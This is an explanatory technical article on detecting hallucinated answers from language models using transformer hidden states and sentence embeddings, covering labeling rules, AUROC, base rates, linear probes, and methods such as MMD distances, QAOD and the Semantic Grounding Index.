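# Transformer embeddings as signals of reliable and hallucinated answers, and how context changes them

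## Embeddings, hallucinations and how detection is scored

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models. It represents text as lists of numbers, called vectors or embeddings, and computes its output from them. The vectors for an answer depend on the question and any other text before it. Researchers have studied whether these vectors also indicate how reliable the answer is, and have built detectors that compute a risk score from them. A higher score indicates that an answer is more likely to be false or unsupported. A detector's measured performance depends on which answers count as wrong and how its scores are evaluated.

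### From tokens to hidden states

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. These vectors do not yet depend on context, so "die", the third token in both "roll the die" and "old soldiers die", starts from the same vector in each. The network then passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced a design with six layers, and the smaller version of BERT, a much-studied transformer from 2018, has twelve.

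Context enters through attention. For each token i, a layer computes a query vector qᵢ, a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. It takes the dot product of one token's query with every token's key, divides by √d, where d is the length of the keys, and applies the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. The output is a weighted sum of the values:

yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where the weights aᵢⱼ are the softmax over j of qᵢ·kⱼ / √d

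Suppose the weights for "die" in "roll the die" are 0.5 on "roll", 0.1 on "the" and 0.4 on "die" itself, so half of the sum comes from "roll". In "old soldiers die", "old" and "soldiers" contribute instead, so the two vectors for "die" already differ after one layer. The layer runs several of these computations in parallel, adds the result to the incoming vector, and passes each position separately through a small network. The output at each token is its hidden state, or contextual embedding, at that layer.

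In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) plotted BERT's vectors for "die" in sentences from Wikipedia and found three well-separated clusters, one for each meaning. Within one cluster, the points lay roughly in order of how many people died. Context also changes vectors in ways that dictionary senses don't explain. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) compared vectors for the same word across sentences and found that they grow less alike in higher layers. Words such as "the" and "of", which hardly have distinct senses, vary among the most. On average, a single fixed vector per word could account for less than 5% of the variation in that word's vectors. Ethayarajh also found that the vectors lie within a narrow cone. In the last layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, two random words have a cosine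 similarity (the usual measure of whether two vectors point the same way, with a maximum of 1) of nearly 1. A raw similarity of 0.95 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how similar the vectors of unrelated words are.

BERT lets every token attend to the whole input. Causal models, which write text one token at a time, apply a mask that sets the attention weight on all later tokens to zero. In "the die landed on six", a causal model's hidden state for "die" can't draw on "landed on six", and only the last token's hidden state can draw on the full sentence.

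### One vector for a whole text

A transformer layer produces one hidden state per token, but many uses need one vector per text. Pooling reduces the hidden states to a single vector. The simplest method averages them. Others take the largest value in each dimension or keep only the hidden state of one chosen token.

Pooling alone gives poor results. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) measured how well the cosine similarity of two sentence vectors tracked human ratings of relatedness. Averaged BERT vectors reached a rank correlation of 0.55, and the vector of the special marker token at the start of the input reached only 0.29. Averaging older, fixed word vectors did better than either, at 0.61. Reimers and Gurevych then fine-tuned BERT on about a million sentence pairs labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, and the correlation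 rose to 0.75. The result is a sentence encoder, a transformer trained to give a whole text one vector so that related texts lie close together. This training rewards relatedness, and a false answer can be closely related to its question.

The survey *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025) explains that embeddings from causal models usually come from the last token, because only that position has access to the complete text. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) describes a bottleneck in this approach, where the influence of an early token on the last one can fade quickly with depth, and last-token vectors get worse as the input grows. Averaging over all tokens can instead dilute a local error. In an answer of 130 tokens, the hidden state of one wrong date makes up less than 1% of the mean, although later tokens may have picked up some trace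 of it through attention. *PoolBench* (2026) compares 19 ways of pooling, including averages over only named entities or content words. The choice of pooling alone can therefore give two detectors built on the same model quite different vectors, and they can also differ in whether the question and answer pass through the model together or separately.

### Two senses of hallucination

The term "hallucination" comes from machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, 2025). In summarisation research, a statement that the source document does not support counts as hallucinated even if it is true. Once people began asking language models questions without supplying a document, the word came to mean fluent content that is false about the world. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*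 (2026) calls conflict with the supplied text "faithfulness hallucination" and conflict with facts about the world "factuality hallucination".

An example from Liu and colleagues shows that an answer's faithfulness to its source can differ from its factual truth. A model receives the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and is asked where Holmes lives. If it answers that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address, the answer is true but contradicts the source. If it answers "221B Baker Street", the source fully supports the answer, but it is false as a claim about a real resident of London. Whether either answer is right therefore depends on which standard applies. Liu and colleagues propose that every benchmark state its reference world and which source takes priority when sources conflict.

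*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines two rules for labeling answers to questions that come with a short reference answer. Under the faithfulness rule, an answer is hallucinated if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. Under the factual rule, it is hallucinated if any claim contradicts the reference, or is specific and untrue. Suppose the question is who wrote *Hamlet* and the reference is "Shakespeare". The answer "Shakespeare, who was born in Stratford-upon-Avon" is hallucinated under the faithfulness rule because the reference does not mention his birthplace, but it passes the factual rule because the birthplace is correct.

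Some studies define hallucination even more broadly. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, labelled 800 answers from real chats and marked 251 as hallucinated. Of these, 157 conflicted with facts and 85 conflicted with the user's request, for instance by describing a drug when the question was how to make it, so an answer could count as hallucinated even if every sentence in it was true.

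### Where the labels come from

Whatever the definition, a detector needs answers already sorted into reliable and hallucinated. The easiest way to sort them is to compare each answer with a reference. Many studies use ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share, and call an answer correct if it scores above some cut-off. Valjakka and colleagues found cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.5 in well-known papers on detection, so the same answer may count as hallucinated in one paper and reliable in another. In *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) used no questions. They cut Wikipedia articles off just before a name, let a model continue, and checked whether the continuation began with that name. This needs no manual labelling, but a true continuation that never mentions the name is labelled "hallucinated".

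Human annotators are the usual standard, but they also disagree with one another. Agreement is often reported as κ, which is 0 when annotators agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Two annotators reached 0.81 on the short factual questions of Valjakka and colleagues, while three reached 0.59 on the real chats of Ren and colleagues. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026), individual annotators working with long source passages were right about 77% of the time, so the team collected up to six votes per sentence. Su and colleagues kept only the items on which both of their annotators agreed. This makes the labels cleaner but probably makes the test easier, because it removes the contested answers.

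The third option is to use another language model as a judge. Valjakka and colleagues tested seven judges against 900 human labels for factual correctness. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was told to apply the faithfulness rule, its agreement with the humans (κ) ranged from 0.02 to 0.31, depending on which model had written the answers. On one set of 300 answers, it disagreed with the human label 144 times, each time rejecting an answer that the annotator had accepted. When it was told to apply the factual rule, its κ rose to between 0.62 and 0.78. The κ for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 changed far less, from 0.69–0.74 to 0.71–0.76. Most of GPT-5.4's apparent errors came from applying a different definition, so a stronger judge would not have fixed them.

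Judges' accuracy also varies with the task. In *HALP* (2026), a study of questions about images, GPT-4 matched the human consensus in 97% of 200 checks, while the judge that Chen and colleagues used on long passages was right 74.9% of the time. Errors of this size distort the measured share of correct answers. If half of all answers are correct, and a judge passes 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones, the measured share will be 60%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction that uses a sample with human labels to estimate the two rates.

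Some benchmarks are built by instructing a model to write false answers, which can then be labelled without anyone judging them. Marín (2026) warns in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* that this text carries traces of the instruction, and a detector may learn those traces instead of anything about error.

### Linear probes

The simplest detector for hidden states is a linear probe. It takes a hidden state h, multiplies each of its numbers by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant b, and squeezes the sum into a probability:

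p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

For a toy hidden state h = (2, −1), weights w = (0.8, 0.5) and b = −0.3, the sum is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8. Since σ(0.8) is about 0.69, the probe gives the answer a 69% chance of being hallucinated. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for hallucinated answers and low for reliable ones, while the language model stays fixed. The weights w define a direction in the space of hidden states, which is where the idea of a "truth direction" comes from.

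A transformer's hidden states have thousands of dimensions, and a probe with 4,000 weights can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred answers, including a random one. Only answers not used in training can show whether the probe has found a pattern. Researchers have to split the data by question or source passage, or near-copies of the training items will end up in the test set. They should also fix the layer and any threshold before using the test answers.

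A probe that passes this test shows that a simple formula can extract the information. It does not show that the language model uses that information, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. It also does not establish what the information is. If most of the wrong answers in a dataset are about obscure people, a probe that detects obscurity will score well. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews this correlational weakness, along with disputes over baselines and how powerful a probe should be.

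Probes and contextual embeddings began as separate lines of work. In the early 2010s, Word2Vec and similar systems gave each word one vector for all its senses. In 2016, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* proposed linear probes for examining a network layer by layer. In 2018, Peters, Neumann and colleagues presented ELMo in *Deep contextualized word representations*. ELMo computed each word's vector from the entire sentence using recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. BERT followed the same year, and researchers soon trained probes on both models to look for parts of speech and grammatical relations. By 2023, Azaria and Mitchell had trained a classifier on a language model's hidden layers to assess truthfulness, and Su and colleagues built on that work a year later.

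### AUROC

Most studies of detection report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots hits against false alarms at every possible threshold. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a random hallucinated answer a higher risk score than a random reliable one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance.

For example, suppose three reliable answers have risk scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two hallucinated answers have scores of 0.5 and 0.9. They form six pairs of one hallucinated and one reliable answer. The hallucinated answer at 0.9 scores higher than all three reliable ones, and the one at 0.5 scores higher than all but the reliable answer at 0.6. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair would count as half.

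AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave it at 0.83, so it doesn't show that a score of 0.9 means a 90% risk of hallucination. It also doesn't determine which threshold to use. Flagging every answer that scores above 0.4 catches both hallucinated answers but also flags a reliable one. Raising the threshold to 0.7 avoids that false alarm but misses one of the hallucinated answers.

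Random labelling errors limit how well a detector can score. Suppose half the answers in a test are hallucinated, and a random tenth of the labels in each group are wrong. A perfect detector would then score 0.90, because it would be marked down for ranking the mislabelled answers correctly. Errors that are not random can instead raise scores. Chen and colleagues found that labels from a model judge inflated the scores of detectors that also rely on language models, presumably because the judge and the detectors made mistakes on the same answers.

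### Base rates

AUROC appeals to researchers partly because, unlike accuracy, it does not depend on how common hallucinations are. If 50 answers in 1,000 are wrong, a program that approves every answer is 95% accurate. But the base rate of hallucinations matters a great deal to a person who has to act on the flags.

Consider those 1,000 answers and a detector that catches 80% of errors while raising a false alarm on 10% of correct answers. It flags 40 of the 50 wrong answers. It also flags 95 of the 950 right ones. Of 135 flags, 95 are mistaken, and a flagged answer has only a 30% chance of being wrong. This share is the detector's precision. With π for the proportion of wrong answers, the general formula, which *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies to detectors of AI-generated images, is

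precision = π × hit rate / (π × hit rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate)

The same detector, with the same AUROC, gives very different service as π changes:

| Wrong answers per 1,000 | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 300 | 240 | 70 | 77% |
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |

Benchmarks are towards the bottom of this table. Chen and colleagues list hallucination rates of 50% for HaluEval and 29% for RAGTruth, two common test sets, and 35% for their own, which used questions picked because they were likely to produce errors. Ren and colleagues found a rate of 31% in real chats, and 60% on mathematics and number problems, but the chats date from the spring and summer of 2023 and reflect the models of that time. Rates also differ widely for a single system across fields of application, from about 6% to 47% in *HALP*.

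When errors are rare, some studies therefore also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the share of errors caught. Random guessing gets a score equal to the proportion of errors in the data. One test in *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) looks for the exact token where a hallucination begins. These tokens are so rare that random guessing would score 0.024, compared with 0.5 on AUROC.

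## Why the question and the answer are encoded together

"Sydney" is the correct answer to "What is the largest city in Australia?" and a wrong answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" A detector that embeds only the answer gets the same vector both times, so it computes the same risk score and can't flag only the wrong answer.

Answers written as full sentences partly avoid this problem. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" repeats the content of the question, so its vector could in principle hold everything needed to judge it. But the answers in many test sets, such as the trivia collection TriviaQA, are often just a name, so a detector also needs the question. It can embed the two texts separately and then combine the vectors (separate encoding), or pass both through a transformer as one sequence (joint encoding).

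### Why adding two scores fails

The simplest way to use separate embeddings is to join the question vector q and the answer vector a end to end and train a linear probe on the result. The probe's weighted sum then splits into a part that depends only on the question and a part that depends only on the answer:

s(q, a) = w₁·q + w₂·a + b = f(q) + g(a)

Here f includes the constant b. Let a higher score mean a more reliable answer, and suppose that f is 0.3 for the "largest city" question and 0.1 for the "capital" question, while g is 0.4 for "Sydney" and 0.2 for "Canberra":

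| | Sydney | Canberra |
|---|---|---|
| Largest city? | 0.7 (correct) | 0.5 (wrong) |
| Capital? | 0.5 (wrong) | 0.3 (correct) |

The scores of the two correct pairs add up to 1.0, and so do the scores of the two wrong pairs. Other values of f and g would change the totals, but the totals would still match, because each one includes both questions and both answers exactly once. No choice of weights can therefore score both correct pairs above both wrong ones, since that would make the correct total larger.

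The AUROC on these four pairs is always exactly 0.5. If "Sydney" scores higher than "Canberra" on the first question, it scores higher by the same amount on the second, where it is the wrong answer. Likewise, if the first question raises the score of "Sydney", it raises the score of "Canberra" by the same amount. Every comparison that comes out right is therefore matched by one that comes out wrong. Turning the sum into a probability with the σ function doesn't change the AUROC, since σ preserves the order of the scores.

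*Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* (2020) discusses the same limit for models that combine text with images, and gives a test for whether a trained model benefits from combining them. The test scores every text with every image, then replaces each score with the average for that text, plus the average for that image, minus the overall average. The result is the closest additive approximation to the model. If it predicts as well as the original, the interactions added nothing on that dataset. In the Australian example, a perfect detector would score the correct pairs 1 and the wrong pairs 0. All the averages would be 0.5, so the additive version would score every pair 0.5.

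Additive scores can still do well on benchmarks without crossed pairs like these, because the question part can reflect which questions are hard and the answer part which answers look suspicious. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in HaluBench, a collection of test sets for contextual hallucination. In the 10,000 answers taken from HaluEval, the reliable ones are mostly short names and the hallucinated ones long sentences, so counting words was enough to reach an AUROC of 0.970.

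### Products, distances and attention

To get all four pairs right, a score has to let the effect of the answer depend on the question. Suppose that each text is represented by a single number, +1 for "largest city" and "Sydney" and −1 for "capital" and "Canberra". Several simple formulas then work:

- The product q × a is 1 for both correct pairs and −1 for both wrong ones.
- The distance |q − a| is 0 for the correct pairs and 2 for the wrong ones. Its square expands to q² + a² − 2qa, so it contains the same product.
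- A small neural network can compute max(0, q + a) + max(0, −q − a), which is 2 for the correct pairs and 0 for the wrong ones.

Attention also multiplies features, because the weight that one token gives to another depends on the dot product of a query and a key. When the question and answer are in one sequence, the first layer therefore multiplies features of the question by features of the answer. A linear probe on the resulting hidden states can then separate the four pairs, because the transformer has already done the multiplication that the probe can't do.

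Encoding the question and answer together does not guarantee that correct and hallucinated answers will separate. The toy numbers already place each correct answer next to its question, but real embeddings would have to encode the fact that Canberra is the capital. An encoder trained to put related texts close together may well put "Sydney" near both questions. A flexible classifier could memorise the Australian pairs without learning to classify pairs about Kazakhstan.

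Encoding two texts together doesn't always help. *SIRIN* (2026), a toolkit for detecting hallucinations, tested encoders that received a question and a passage together and had to predict whether the passage answered the question. ModernBERT, a recent general-purpose encoder, had an AUROC of 0.500, which is chance level. DeBERTa-v3, which had prior training in natural language inference (judging whether one text follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another), reached 0.913. Attention could relate the two texts in both models, but only DeBERTa-v3 had learned a relation useful for the task. Some sentence encoders also stay near chance when they process a question and answer as one text.

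### How the two texts meet inside the model

A cross-encoder processes the question and answer as one sequence. If it is built on a bidirectional encoder such as BERT, the input "What is the capital of Australia? Sydney" begins with a special marker and has a separator between the question and answer. In the first layer, "Sydney" attends to "capital" and "Australia", and "capital" attends to "Sydney". In the second layer, each token attends to vectors that already combine information from both texts. Replacing "Sydney" with "Canberra" can therefore change every hidden state in the sequence, including those of the question. After the last layer, a small classifier turns the opening marker's hidden state into a score.

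In a left-to-right language model, the causal mask lets the answer "Sydney" attend to the whole question but stops the question's tokens from attending to the answer. Volodichev and colleagues point out that the outputs at prompt positions therefore do not depend on the response. Replacing "Sydney" with "Canberra" changes the hidden state at that position and any later ones, but not the question's hidden states. If the answer came first in the input, the question's hidden states would depend on the answer, and the answer's hidden states would contain nothing about the question.

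This matters for pooling. Suppose that a prompt with a retrieved passage has 475 tokens and the answer has 25. The average over all 500 hidden states is

h̄ = 0.95 × (average over the prompt) + 0.05 × (average over the answer)

The first term is identical for every answer to that prompt. A linear probe can use it to estimate the question's difficulty, but not to tell a right answer from a wrong one. Averaging over only the answer tokens removes this term, and the average still represents the question because the answer tokens attended to it. In a bidirectional encoder, the question's hidden states also reflect the answer, so including them in the average is less wasteful.

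An experiment on attention patterns in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (van Dijk, 2026) fits this account. Van Dijk measured how concentrated the attention weights were in each part of a small Llama model, and trained a linear probe on these measurements to predict whether answers to TriviaQA questions were correct. The AUROC was 0.871 with measurements from the answer tokens, 0.767 from the prompt tokens, and 0.822 from both, so adding the prompt made the detector worse. The prompt measurements were fixed before the model wrote its answer, so the 0.767 must come from some kind of question-only shortcut.

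Separate encoding does have one large advantage in search engines, where it takes far fewer passes through the encoder. Comparing 1,000 questions with 1,000 documents takes 2,000 passes if each text is embedded separately, and a million if each pair is encoded jointly. A hallucination detector gains much less, because each answer usually comes with only one question. If the detector uses hidden states from the generating model, that model has already encoded the question and answer together while generating the answer.

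### Distances between prompt and answer

A detector can also compare the hidden states of the prompt directly with those of the answer. Oblovatny, Kuleshova and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Distances-Based Hallucination Detection in LLMs with RAG*, do this for retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which a model answers from documents supplied with the question. They work with attention heads, the parallel attention computations within a layer. Each head produces one vector per token, so the prompt and the answer form two clouds of points. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart the clouds are:

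MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 × mean k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are vectors from the prompt, and y and y′ are vectors from the answer. The kernel k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖₁/σ) measures similarity. It equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The terms cancel if the clouds overlap completely, while MMD is large if they are far apart because the last term nearly vanishes.

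MMD values for long and short answers aren't directly comparable. The method therefore recalculates MMD 2,048 times with random weights on the tokens to estimate how large it would be if both clouds came from the same distribution. It then ranks the observed value among these results to get a score between 0 and 1. The final score averages the scores from at most six heads, chosen with labelled examples.

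The results vary widely by dataset. Oblovatny and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.93 for Mistral-7B, 0.78 for Llama-2-7B and 0.94 for Llama-2-13B on answers to SQuAD questions, which come with a short passage. The scores are 0.64 to 0.69 on MS MARCO, a set of search questions with retrieved text, and 0.53 to 0.60 on news summaries. The method beat most of its nine baselines, which include the entropy of the model's predictions and measures of agreement between repeated answers. However, maximum entropy did slightly better for Llama-2-7B on both MS MARCO and news. The method uses labels, but none of the baselines is a probe trained on labelled hidden states. The paper's main results for XSum, a summarisation set, appear to be a copying error, because they repeat the SQuAD column, with 0.93 for Mistral, while later tables give 0.59.

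It is also unclear whether hallucinated answers should lie closer to the prompt or farther from it. The first version of the paper, from June 2025, used a trainable deep kernel, in which a small neural network transformed the vectors before they were compared. The network was trained to make the distance more sensitive to hallucination. That version reported that hallucinated answers were closer to their prompts, perhaps because they merely rephrased them. The later version uses the fixed kernel above and reports that hallucinated answers are farther away. This may be partly because it ranks heads by how much farther hallucinated answers lie from the prompt than reliable ones, which excludes heads with the opposite pattern. Distance from the prompt evidently does not mean the same thing in every head. When the heads were selected using MNLI, a dataset for natural language inference, instead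 of labelled hallucinations, the AUROC on SQuAD fell to between 0.40 and 0.43. With heads selected using SNLI, a similar dataset, it was 0.86 for Mistral and 0.94 for the larger Llama model.

### Removing the question from the answer vector

Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, propose question-answer orthogonal decomposition, or QAOD. Instead of measuring a distance, it subtracts the part of the answer's hidden state that points in the same direction as the question's. At each layer, h_Q is the hidden state of the question's last token and h_A that of the answer's last token. The remaining component is

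v⊥ = h_A − (h_A·h_Q / ‖h_Q‖²) h_Q

For example, with h_Q = (2, 0) and h_A = (3, 1), the dot product is 6 and ‖h_Q‖² is 4. The method subtracts (6/4) × (2, 0) = (3, 0) from h_A, which leaves v⊥ = (0, 1), a vector at a right angle to h_Q. The formula contains the product h_A·h_Q, so it is not an additive combination of question and answer.

The rest of the method selects features and trains a classifier:

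1. It scores every layer by how far apart the average vectors for correct and wrong answers lie, relative to the spread within each group.
2. It picks 15 layers with high scores, penalising those whose vectors resemble ones already chosen. Otherwise it would mostly pick neighbouring layers with similar information.
3. Within each layer, it keeps the dimensions that best separate the two groups.
4. It trains a small neural network on either v⊥ alone or v⊥ together with the question's hidden state.

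Yao and colleagues tested four language models on TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions (real search queries) and BioASQ (biomedical questions). An answer counted as correct on SQuAD if it shared enough words with the reference, and on the other datasets if a language model judged that it meant the same as the reference. The eight baselines included Su and colleagues' detector and Azaria and Mitchell's SAPLMA, a classifier that uses the answer's hidden states.

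When training and test questions came from the same dataset, the version with the question's hidden state had the highest AUROC in all 16 combinations of model and dataset. Its lead over SAPLMA ranged from about 0.01 to 0.07. On TriviaQA with Qwen3-14B, it scored 0.901 and SAPLMA scored 0.855. The method added about 2% to the time to generate an answer.

The more interesting test applied detectors trained on the three general datasets to BioASQ, without further training. v⊥ alone did best, with AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.78, while SAPLMA scored between 0.55 and 0.64. Adding the question's hidden state, which had helped before, lowered performance on all four models. It had presumably helped by identifying features of the questions in the training datasets, and those features are of little use for biomedical questions.

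These figures come from a single random seed. Over five seeds, the lead on Qwen3-14B is still large (0.777 against 0.514). On the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, SAPLMA's average rises to 0.724, and the lead shrinks from 0.14 to 0.04.

Yao and colleagues explain the better transfer by showing that the part of the answer vector along the question's direction shifts most between general and biomedical questions, while v⊥, the part left after removing that direction, shifts least. On Qwen3-14B, using all layers, removing the question's direction reduced the vectors' alignment with the dataset's domain from 0.207 to 0.114 and their alignment with the correctness labels from 0.099 to 0.068. The projection therefore removes some information about correctness, but proportionately less than it removes about the domain. After feature selection, v⊥ aligned slightly better with the correctness labels than the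 full answer vector did.

### Encoders trained to judge the pair

Another option is to fine-tune a bidirectional encoder on labelled examples, so that it learns directly how an answer should relate to its source. *Fast and Faithful* (2026) describes a typical design for RAG. The encoder takes the retrieved context, the question and the response, divided by separators, and classifies each response token as supported or hallucinated. Training counts errors only on response tokens. A program can then highlight unsupported words, or flag the whole answer if it contains any. Training on datasets in which nearly every answer is hallucinated made the detector too likely to predict hallucinations.

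Retrieved documents are often too long for an encoder. *Grounded in Context* (Gerner, Madvil and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the software company Deepchecks that keeps the encoder's input within 512 tokens. It splits the answer into claims of up to 60 tokens, discards greetings and other text that makes no factual claim, and retrieves the most relevant parts of the source for each remaining claim. An encoder trained on natural language inference then estimates the probability that the source supports the claim. The encoder's input includes the claim and the retrieved text but not the question. That works for a claim such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia", but an answer that consists only of "Sydney" makes no claim that can be checked without the question.

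On RAGTruth, the system described in the paper scored an F1 of 0.72 out of a maximum of 1. F1 combines precision with the share of errors caught. Two encoders trained on RAGTruth itself scored 0.65 and 0.79. Gerner and colleagues report 0.83 for Deepchecks' current product, but that product uses a proprietary encoder and other unspecified improvements.

*HalluCounter* (Urlana, Kanumolu and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-encoder without any source document. A DeBERTa model trained on natural language inference receives the question and one response, and returns scores for entailment, neutrality and contradiction. A second classifier combines these with similar scores from comparing several responses to the same question with one another. AUROC on *Jeopardy!* questions ranged from 0.60 for responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.89 for responses from an 8-billion-parameter one.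 The question-response scores are hard to interpret because natural language inference compares statements, and "What is the capital of Australia?" neither entails nor contradicts "Sydney". The encoder may detect that a person's name doesn't answer a question about a city, but its training task doesn't require it to store which city is the capital.

Probing a language model that processes both texts together can work better than fine-tuning an encoder on them. On RAGTruth's question-answering portion, *SIRIN* reports AUROCs of 0.802 to 0.816 for fine-tuned encoders and 0.880 for the best probe. On RAGTruth's summaries, the encoders scored about 0.63, while a probe that pools tokens by learned attention weights scored 0.828.

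Volodichev and colleagues probed observer models, which had not written the answers. A frozen 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model received the context, question and answer in one sequence. The probe used the mean and standard deviation of one middle layer's hidden states over the answer tokens, compressed to 64 numbers. Its AUROC was 0.869 on RAGTruth questions, 0.846 on a filtered version of HaluBench and 0.807 on TRIVIA+, the benchmark of Chen and colleagues. MiniCheck-7B, a larger model built to check claims against documents, scored 0.881, 0.822 and 0.751 on the same benchmarks. Unlike MiniCheck, the probes were trained on examples from each benchmark. Asking the same Qwen3 model directly whether the answer was supported gave 0.769, 0.799 and 0.753, so its hidden states contained information that prompting did not reveal.

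### Comparing the options on the same data

The closest thing to a direct comparison of question, answer and combined features is an ablation by Yao and colleagues. They kept the method of selecting features fixed, trained on the three general datasets and tested on BioASQ:

| Features | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Question's hidden state only | 0.711 | 0.730 |
| Answer's hidden state only | 0.661 | 0.724 |
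| Both, joined end to end | 0.699 | 0.761 |
| Answer, minus a random direction | 0.642 | 0.726 |
| Answer, minus the question's direction (v⊥) | 0.767 | 0.775 |

On both models, a detector that used only the question did better than one that used only the answer's hidden state. For Qwen3-14B, it also did better than a detector that used both. Much of these detectors' transfer to biomedical questions may therefore have come from predicting which questions the model would get wrong. Subtracting the question's direction improved on plain concatenation by 0.07 on the smaller model, but by only 0.014 on the larger one.

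In the row for the answer alone, the model still processed the question and answer in one pass, so the answer's last token had already attended to the question. Joining the two hidden states is not additive in the sense of the Australian example, because the answer's vector changes with the question. The table compares ways of reading out a joint encoding, so it can't show how much joint encoding contributes.

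Volodichev and colleagues include a detector that uses only the words of the answer, without the question, and gives rare words more weight. It scored 0.726 on RAGTruth questions, 0.663 on filtered HaluBench and 0.658 on TRIVIA+. The Qwen3-4B probe scored 0.14 to 0.18 higher on each. But the answer-only detector relies on word counts, while the probe relies on a language model with billions of parameters, so some of the gap would probably remain even if the language model processed the answer by itself.

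A cleaner experiment would run one model on the same pairs in four ways: the question alone, the answer alone, the two embedded separately, and both in one sequence. Each question should appear once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, and each answer should be right once and wrong once, as in the Australian example. Any score based on only one of the texts would then have an AUROC of exactly 0.5, and an additive score would have the same average for right and wrong pairs. None of these studies reports such a test.

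## What sentence embeddings reveal about a single answer

Checking an answer with a sentence encoder takes less computation than joint encoding. The encoder turns the question, the answer and any retrieved passage into one vector each, and a detector compares the angles between them. This takes a few milliseconds and doesn't need the generating model's hidden states, which companies that sell a model over the internet usually don't provide. What a detector can learn from the angles depends on which texts the encoder was trained to place close together.

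### What contrastive training rewards

Most current sentence encoders learn through contrastive training. The training data consist of pairs of related texts, such as a question and a passage that answers it. The encoder processes a batch of pairs at a time, and for each question the passages from the other pairs serve as unrelated examples, or negatives. A common loss function, InfoNCE, is

L = −ln( exp(s⁺/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ) )

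Here s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the question and its own passage, the sum runs over every passage in the batch, and τ is a constant. If τ is 0.1 and the question has a similarity of 0.8 with its own passage and 0.1 with each of three others, the fraction is 0.997 and the loss is 0.003, so training has almost nothing left to correct.

The encoder can do this without representing what is true. If the question is why the Earth has seasons, and the other passages are about pastry, tax law and football, the encoder only has to place axial tilt near seasons. The misconception that seasons come from changes in the Earth's distance from the Sun is about the same topic, so it will probably be nearby too. The loss would push it away only if the batch contained it. If the misconception replaced one of the unrelated passages and had a similarity of 0.75, the loss would jump to 0.48. Developers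 often add difficult negatives, but these are usually passages that don't answer the question, rather than false answers to it.

Relatedness is more informative when a correct text is available for comparison. *IRIT-Berger-Levrault at SemEval-2024* (Bendahman, Pinel-Sauvagnat and colleagues, 2024) describes an entry in a competition on detecting hallucinations in translations, paraphrases and definitions. In one example, a system translated a French sentence as "I've got the floor and the furniture", while the reference translation was "I polished up the floor and furniture". The team's best detector flagged any output whose cosine similarity to the reference was below about 0.85. It was right on 78% of test items, while two language models prompted for a verdict scored 52% to 68%. The best entries in the competition's two tracks reached 81% and 85%. But a person asking a question normally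 has no reference answer, so a detector has to compare the answer with the question or with retrieved text.

### The Semantic Grounding Index

Marín (2025), in *Semantic Grounding Index*, proposed a score for retrieval-augmented generation that uses both comparisons. Let q, c and r be the vectors of the question, the retrieved context and the response. The angle θ between two vectors is the arccosine of their cosine similarity, and the index is

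SGI = θ(r, q) / θ(r, c)

An SGI above 1 means the response is closer to the context than to the question. For example, a response 60° from the question and 40° from the context has an SGI of 1.5. A response that mostly repeats the question might be 30° from the question and 50° from the context, giving an SGI of 0.6. Marín expected hallucinated answers to stay close to the question in this way, and called this "semantic laziness".

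SGI can't vary much when the question and context are close together. By the triangle inequality, a response's angles to the two can differ by at most θ(q, c). If the question and context are only 10° apart, a response 40° from the context must be between 30° and 50° from the question. Its SGI then lies between 0.75 and 1.25, whether or not the context supports it. If the question and context are 70° apart, the range is 0.75 to 2.75. Marín sorted 5,000 answers from HaluEval into thirds by θ(q, c), and the AUROC rose from 0.72 in the closest third to 0.83 in the farthest. The AUROC was also higher for longer answers, at 0.89 for the longest third and 0.77 for the shortest.

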